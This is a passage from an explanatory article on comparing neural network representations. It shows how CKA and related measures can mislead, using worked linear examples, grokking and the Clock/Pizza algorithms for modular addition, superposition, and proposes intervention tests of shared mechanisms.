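| C | $u$ | $3v$ | unit 1, which gives $u$ | 0.11 | 11 |
| D | $u$ | $3v$ | one third of unit 2, which gives $v$ | 0.11 | 10.1 |

Networks A and C give the same output for every possible input, but their hidden layers have a CKA of $1/\sqrt{82}\approx0.11$. Networks C and D have identical hidden layers but compute different functions, as in the first worked example.

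A and B have the smallest weights that can do the task, and their hidden layers differ only by a rotation. Braun and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. They classify the solutions with the lowest possible training error by what else each solution minimises. Here $H$ contains the hidden activations for all training inputs.

| Type of solution | Also minimises | Hidden Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|
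| General | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert H\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | unique |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | unique |

"Almost arbitrary" is meant literally. In one general solution, the hidden representations of the inputs form the shape of an elephant.

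The two unique Gram matrices have simple formulas. Let $X_0$ contain the inputs and $\hat Y$ the network's outputs, with one row per input, and let $M=W_2W_1$. Rewritten in this notation, the results are

$$K_{\text{representation}}=(\hat Y\hat Y^{\mathsf T})^{1/2},\qquad K_{\text{weight}}=X_0\,(M^{\mathsf T}M)^{1/2}X_0^{\mathsf T}.$$

Two networks with the same outputs are guaranteed a CKA of 1 only if both have the minimum representation norm or both have the minimum weight norm. If each minimises a different norm, their CKA can be below 1, because the formula for the minimum weight norm also depends on how the inputs vary.

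Braun and colleagues also investigated what might lead a network to a unique arrangement. Robustness to noise in the weights does, but accuracy on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not, because these depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. In network C, an error of $\delta$ in the weight from unit 2 to the output adds $3\delta v$ to the output. The same error has no effect in network A because unit 2 outputs zero.

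Two networks can thus generalise equally well without having similar hidden layers. The formula for the minimum representation norm also implies that linear networks of this type would have a CKA of 1 on the training inputs if they had enough input dimensions to memorise the same shuffled labels, even though the labels follow no rule. The memorising CNNs of 2018 had dissimilar representations, but they were deep and non-linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

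Braun and colleagues tested how common measures behave as they moved step by step through sets of weights that all computed the same function. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably for least-squares solutions and stayed constant between minimum-norm solutions. Linear regression scores depended more on the types of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. The simulations did not include CKA, but CKA compares the same Gram matrices as RSA after centring, so it would be affected similarly.

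Non-linear networks have much of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained an MLP with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until together the activations resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Other changes, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, preserve the outputs exactly. These changes did not affect test error, but most of the enlarged networks lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights.

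*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that minimal solutions to the same hard task should be similar after differences in scale and duplication are removed, and that a low CKA measured before this step proves little. It excludes comparisons between trained and untrained networks because they do not solve the same task. The argument does not cover comparisons between a memorising and a generalising network either, because they fit different labels and so solve different tasks.

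### From memorising to generalising

Modular addition gives the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by a fixed number $p$. Clock faces use $p=12$, so 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. Researchers train a network on some of the $p^2$ possible pairs $(a, b)$ and test it on the others. Under some conditions, the network fits the training pairs early but answers the test pairs correctly only much later, which researchers call grokking. The same network therefore memorises early in training and generalises later. Unlike the networks trained on shuffled labels, it memorises correct answers.

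In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reconstructed the algorithm of a small transformer trained on this task. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), they divided its training into three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The general algorithm develops during circuit formation, while the memorised answers still interfere with it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that test accuracy jumps during cleanup, once the general algorithm can compete with the memorised one. The parts of the network that produce the jump therefore exist before it happens.

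The finished network usually places the numbers around a circle, a pattern that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) traces through seven earlier studies. The number $t$ becomes the point $(\cos wt,\sin wt)$, where $w=2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. Networks typically use several circles with different frequencies. For one simple MLP, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derived a full set of weights in which waves of all frequencies reinforce one another at the correct answer.

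A network can reach this solution without grokking. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with one hidden layer on 70% of the pairs for $p=113$. With large initial weights it grokked, and with small ones its training and test accuracy rose at similar times. Most units in both versions responded to a single frequency. In some settings, however, the networks with small initial weights encoded these features more compactly, since they tolerated the removal of many more weights.

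Manning-Coe and colleagues also trained a small CNN to classify simulated 16-by-16 grids of magnetic spins as ordered or disordered. Whether or not the network had grokked, every unit in its final hidden layer tracked the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring spins differ. This is the closest example to an image CNN, but the analysis identifies a feature the network uses, not the full algorithm that computes it.

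### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, proposed that networks add numbers on the circle in at least two ways. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described, works as follows:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle.
2. Add their angles. This requires multiplication, since $\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$.
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest at the correct answer.

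The Pizza algorithm starts in the same way but then takes the midpoint between the two points. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 0 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. The direction of the line identifies the answer, and a network can find it using absolute values instead of multiplication. The score for candidate $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

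The first factor is small when $a$ and $b$ lie almost opposite each other. For example, 11 and 5 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. Using several circles helps, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with $p=59$. One had the usual attention mechanism, which lets a network vary how strongly it draws on each input token. In the other, attention was constant, which makes the network equivalent to an MLP. Both answered correctly, but several tests distinguished them:

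| Test | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's sensitivity to $a$ and to $b$ | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same $a-b$, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the six strongest embedding directions | 91.4% | 100% |

The results for the network with constant attention fit Pizza, which treats $a$ and $b$ symmetrically and gives scores that depend on their difference. When the researchers reduced that network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The two algorithms do not cover every solution, since only 34% of the study's one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, including networks with attention between the two extremes.

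### One algorithm or several

Two papers from 2025 dispute that these networks learned fundamentally different solutions. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and found that a typical first-layer unit responds to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ of the same frequency.

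They interpret the whole network as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for instance, that a number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and a few frequencies together identify the correct one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$.

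McCracken and colleagues tested the interpretation by replacing units with fitted waves. MLPs of every depth could keep 100% test accuracy when waves in $a$ and $b$ replaced the units in all hidden layers. In transformers, replacing the units after the first layer also required waves in $a+b$. Under this interpretation, Clock and Pizza are different implementations of one abstract algorithm, which MLPs and transformers share.

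Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally. They took the Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the first-layer units after attention by frequency, and found each group's principal directions. In both networks, two directions explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. An MLP that adds the two embeddings produced the same disc. In another MLP, which receives the embeddings side by side, four directions each explained about 25% of the variance, and the points lay on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface on which $a$ and $b$ remain separate.

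In this layer, the two MLPs therefore differ more from each other than one of them does from the transformers. The shared disc does not fully settle the dispute, because the networks' output scores still depend on $a-b$ to different degrees, and later steps may use the disc differently. Whether two networks have the same mechanism also depends on the level of description, since they can share the abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues and still combine $a$ and $b$ in different ways.

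### What CKA would register

These studies base their conclusions on weights, units, principal directions and interventions, not on CKA, but the formulas are precise enough to calculate what linear CKA would be. The table assumes all $p^2$ pairs for an odd prime $p$ and a single frequency per network.

| Comparison | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Two Pizza midpoints, same frequency | 1 |
| Two Pizza midpoints, different frequencies | 0 |
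| Pizza midpoint and Clock angle sum, same frequency | 0 |
| Pizza and Clock output scores, same frequency | 0.81 |
| Disc and torus, same frequency | 0.71 |

The zeros arise because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all pairs $(a,b)$, as are a wave in $a$ and a wave in $a+b$. For the output scores, the Pizza factor $r=|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ averages about $2/\pi$ and its square averages $1/2$, so CKA is $(2/\pi)^2/(1/2)\approx0.81$. For the disc and the torus, CKA is $1/\sqrt2$, whereas mean CCA would be 1 because the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

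CKA would therefore detect the difference between Clock and Pizza in the layer that combines the inputs. But it would give the same score of 0 to two Pizza networks that follow the same steps with different frequencies. With $p=59$, there are 29 distinct frequencies. If two networks each use three random frequencies with equal strength, their expected CKA is $3/29\approx0.10$.

The score is low because each input $(a,b)$ in one network is matched with the same $(a,b)$ in the other. A circle with frequency $k$ is the frequency-1 circle with the numbers in a different order. Matching $(a,b)$ with $(ma,mb)$ instead, for a suitable multiplier $m$, raises the CKA between two Pizza networks with one frequency each from 0 to 1. McCracken and colleagues reorder the numbers in this way before comparing units. Nobody knows of an equivalent reordering for CIFAR-10 images that would show whether two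 memorising networks follow the same procedure.

CKA could also be misleading about the change from memorising to generalising. Suppose a layer in mid-training already contains the final disc, with variance 1 along each of its two directions, as well as memorised details uncorrelated with it. As with the thousand random columns in the stitching example, the score depends on how the extra variance is spread. The layer's CKA with the finished disc is 0.82 if the details have variance 0.1 along each of 100 directions, but only 0.14 if the same total variance lies along a single direction. Neither score shows whether the network's answers still depend on the memorised details.

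### Features that a network uses equally but represents unequally

The earlier example with a CKA of 81/82 relied on a strong shared feature that was irrelevant to the task. Features that matter equally to a network's output can also differ greatly in strength. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to output several known features of their inputs. The networks tended to represent a feature more strongly if it was easy to compute, such as a linear function of the input, if they learned it earlier, or if it appeared more often in training. These properties had little effect on the role each feature played in the network's output.

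*Representation biases* (2025), a later paper by Lampinen and colleagues, discusses the causes of this gap. Training a network on the hard feature first narrows the gap, so the order of learning explains part of it. The gap may also arise because a non-linear feature can be represented in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another.

Suppose a layer contains an easy feature with nine times the variance of a hard one, and the output uses both. The layer's CKA with a layer that contains only the hard feature is then 0.11, as for networks A and C. Someone could wrongly conclude from this score that the network hardly does the hard task.

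Shuffled labels are an extreme case of a hard feature, because no simple function of the image predicts them. When only some labels are shuffled, the true ones are easier to learn. If easier features also dominate the hidden layers of image networks, those layers would mainly represent the true classes. This would raise the network's CKA with a generalising network, even if it outputs memorised labels for many training images.

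### Features that share units

Networks can also represent the same features and get low similarity scores. If most features are rarely active, a layer can represent more features than it has units by letting several features share each unit, which researchers call superposition. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) examined measures that match or predict individual units. If a unit in one network responds to one feature and its best match in another responds equally to three, the correlation between the two units is only $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$.

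In one study, researchers trained pairs of small networks to compress and reconstruct 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random initialisation, but they distributed their shared features over their units differently. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Comparing these features instead of the original units sharply raised the matching score for the pairs with 16 and 32 units. It lowered the score for the pair with 8 units, possibly because these networks had few features in common.

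*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that CKA does not depend on which unit carries a feature, but does depend on which features overlap. Suppose three uncorrelated features $z_1,z_2,z_3$ have equal variance, are never negative and are almost never active together.

- Network A has the units $z_1$ and $z_2-z_3$.
- Network B has the units $z_1-z_2$ and $z_3$.
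- Network C has the units $z_1$ and $z_2$.

Networks A and B both preserve all three features, since the sign of the shared unit shows which feature is active. Network C has lost $z_3$. Yet the CKA between A and B, $3/5=0.60$, is lower than the CKA between A and C, $2/\sqrt{10}\approx0.63$.

The effect can be much larger. If two networks independently compress the same $n$ features into $m$ units at random, Liu and colleagues' result gives a CKA of about $m/(m+n)$. With 1,000 features and 100 units, this is 0.09. Random, independent compression is close to a worst case, because networks trained on the same data may pack their features in related ways. Liu and colleagues also tested pretrained image encoders and found that regression scores usually rose when they used sparse autoencoder features as predictors. This correction is imperfect because autoencoders trained on the same data can find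 different features.

The 2018 ablation study suggested that memorising networks have to pack more information into the same number of units. If so, this could make them look less alike than generalising networks do, even if they store the same features. Nobody has tested this on networks trained with shuffled labels.

### Interventions that test a shared mechanism

Two networks can therefore have a high similarity score but different mechanisms, as the linear networks C and D do, or a low score but the same mechanism, as two Pizza networks with different frequencies can. To establish whether two networks share a mechanism, researchers need to propose an intermediate quantity, change it inside each network, and check whether the outputs change as the mechanism predicts.

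One way to test a proposed algorithm is to remove everything except the quantity it is thought to use. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of $a-b$, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. This test is more informative than removing random units because the two algorithms should produce different errors. McCracken and colleagues replaced units with fitted waves, which tests the opposite claim, that the proposed quantity is sufficient.

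Swapping activations between inputs is a more specific test. Suppose a torus network is adding 3 and 4, and researchers replace its components for $a$, at every frequency, with those from a run on 10 and 20. If the network uses these components as proposed, it should output 14, the sum of 10 and 4. A disc network has already mixed $a$ and $b$, so it has no separate component for $a$ to swap. Replacing its whole disc should make it output 30.

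A similar experiment could test two networks that memorised the same shuffled labels. In each network, researchers would use some of the training images to find a subspace that seems to carry the shuffled label. They would then take pairs of other training images, swap only their activations in that subspace, and check whether the predicted labels swap too. If the labels swap in both networks, but swapping the rest of the activations has no effect, both networks use an intermediate code for the label. Repeating the swap at earlier layers would show whether they build the code in the same way.

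The two networks don't have to match in width or layout, so the test would also work for an MLP and a CNN. It is stricter than stitching with a joining layer trained on the task, because researchers predict how each answer should change before making the swap. As a control, they should also swap random subspaces with the same amount of variance, since mixing parts of two images can produce activations that the later layers don't normally receive.
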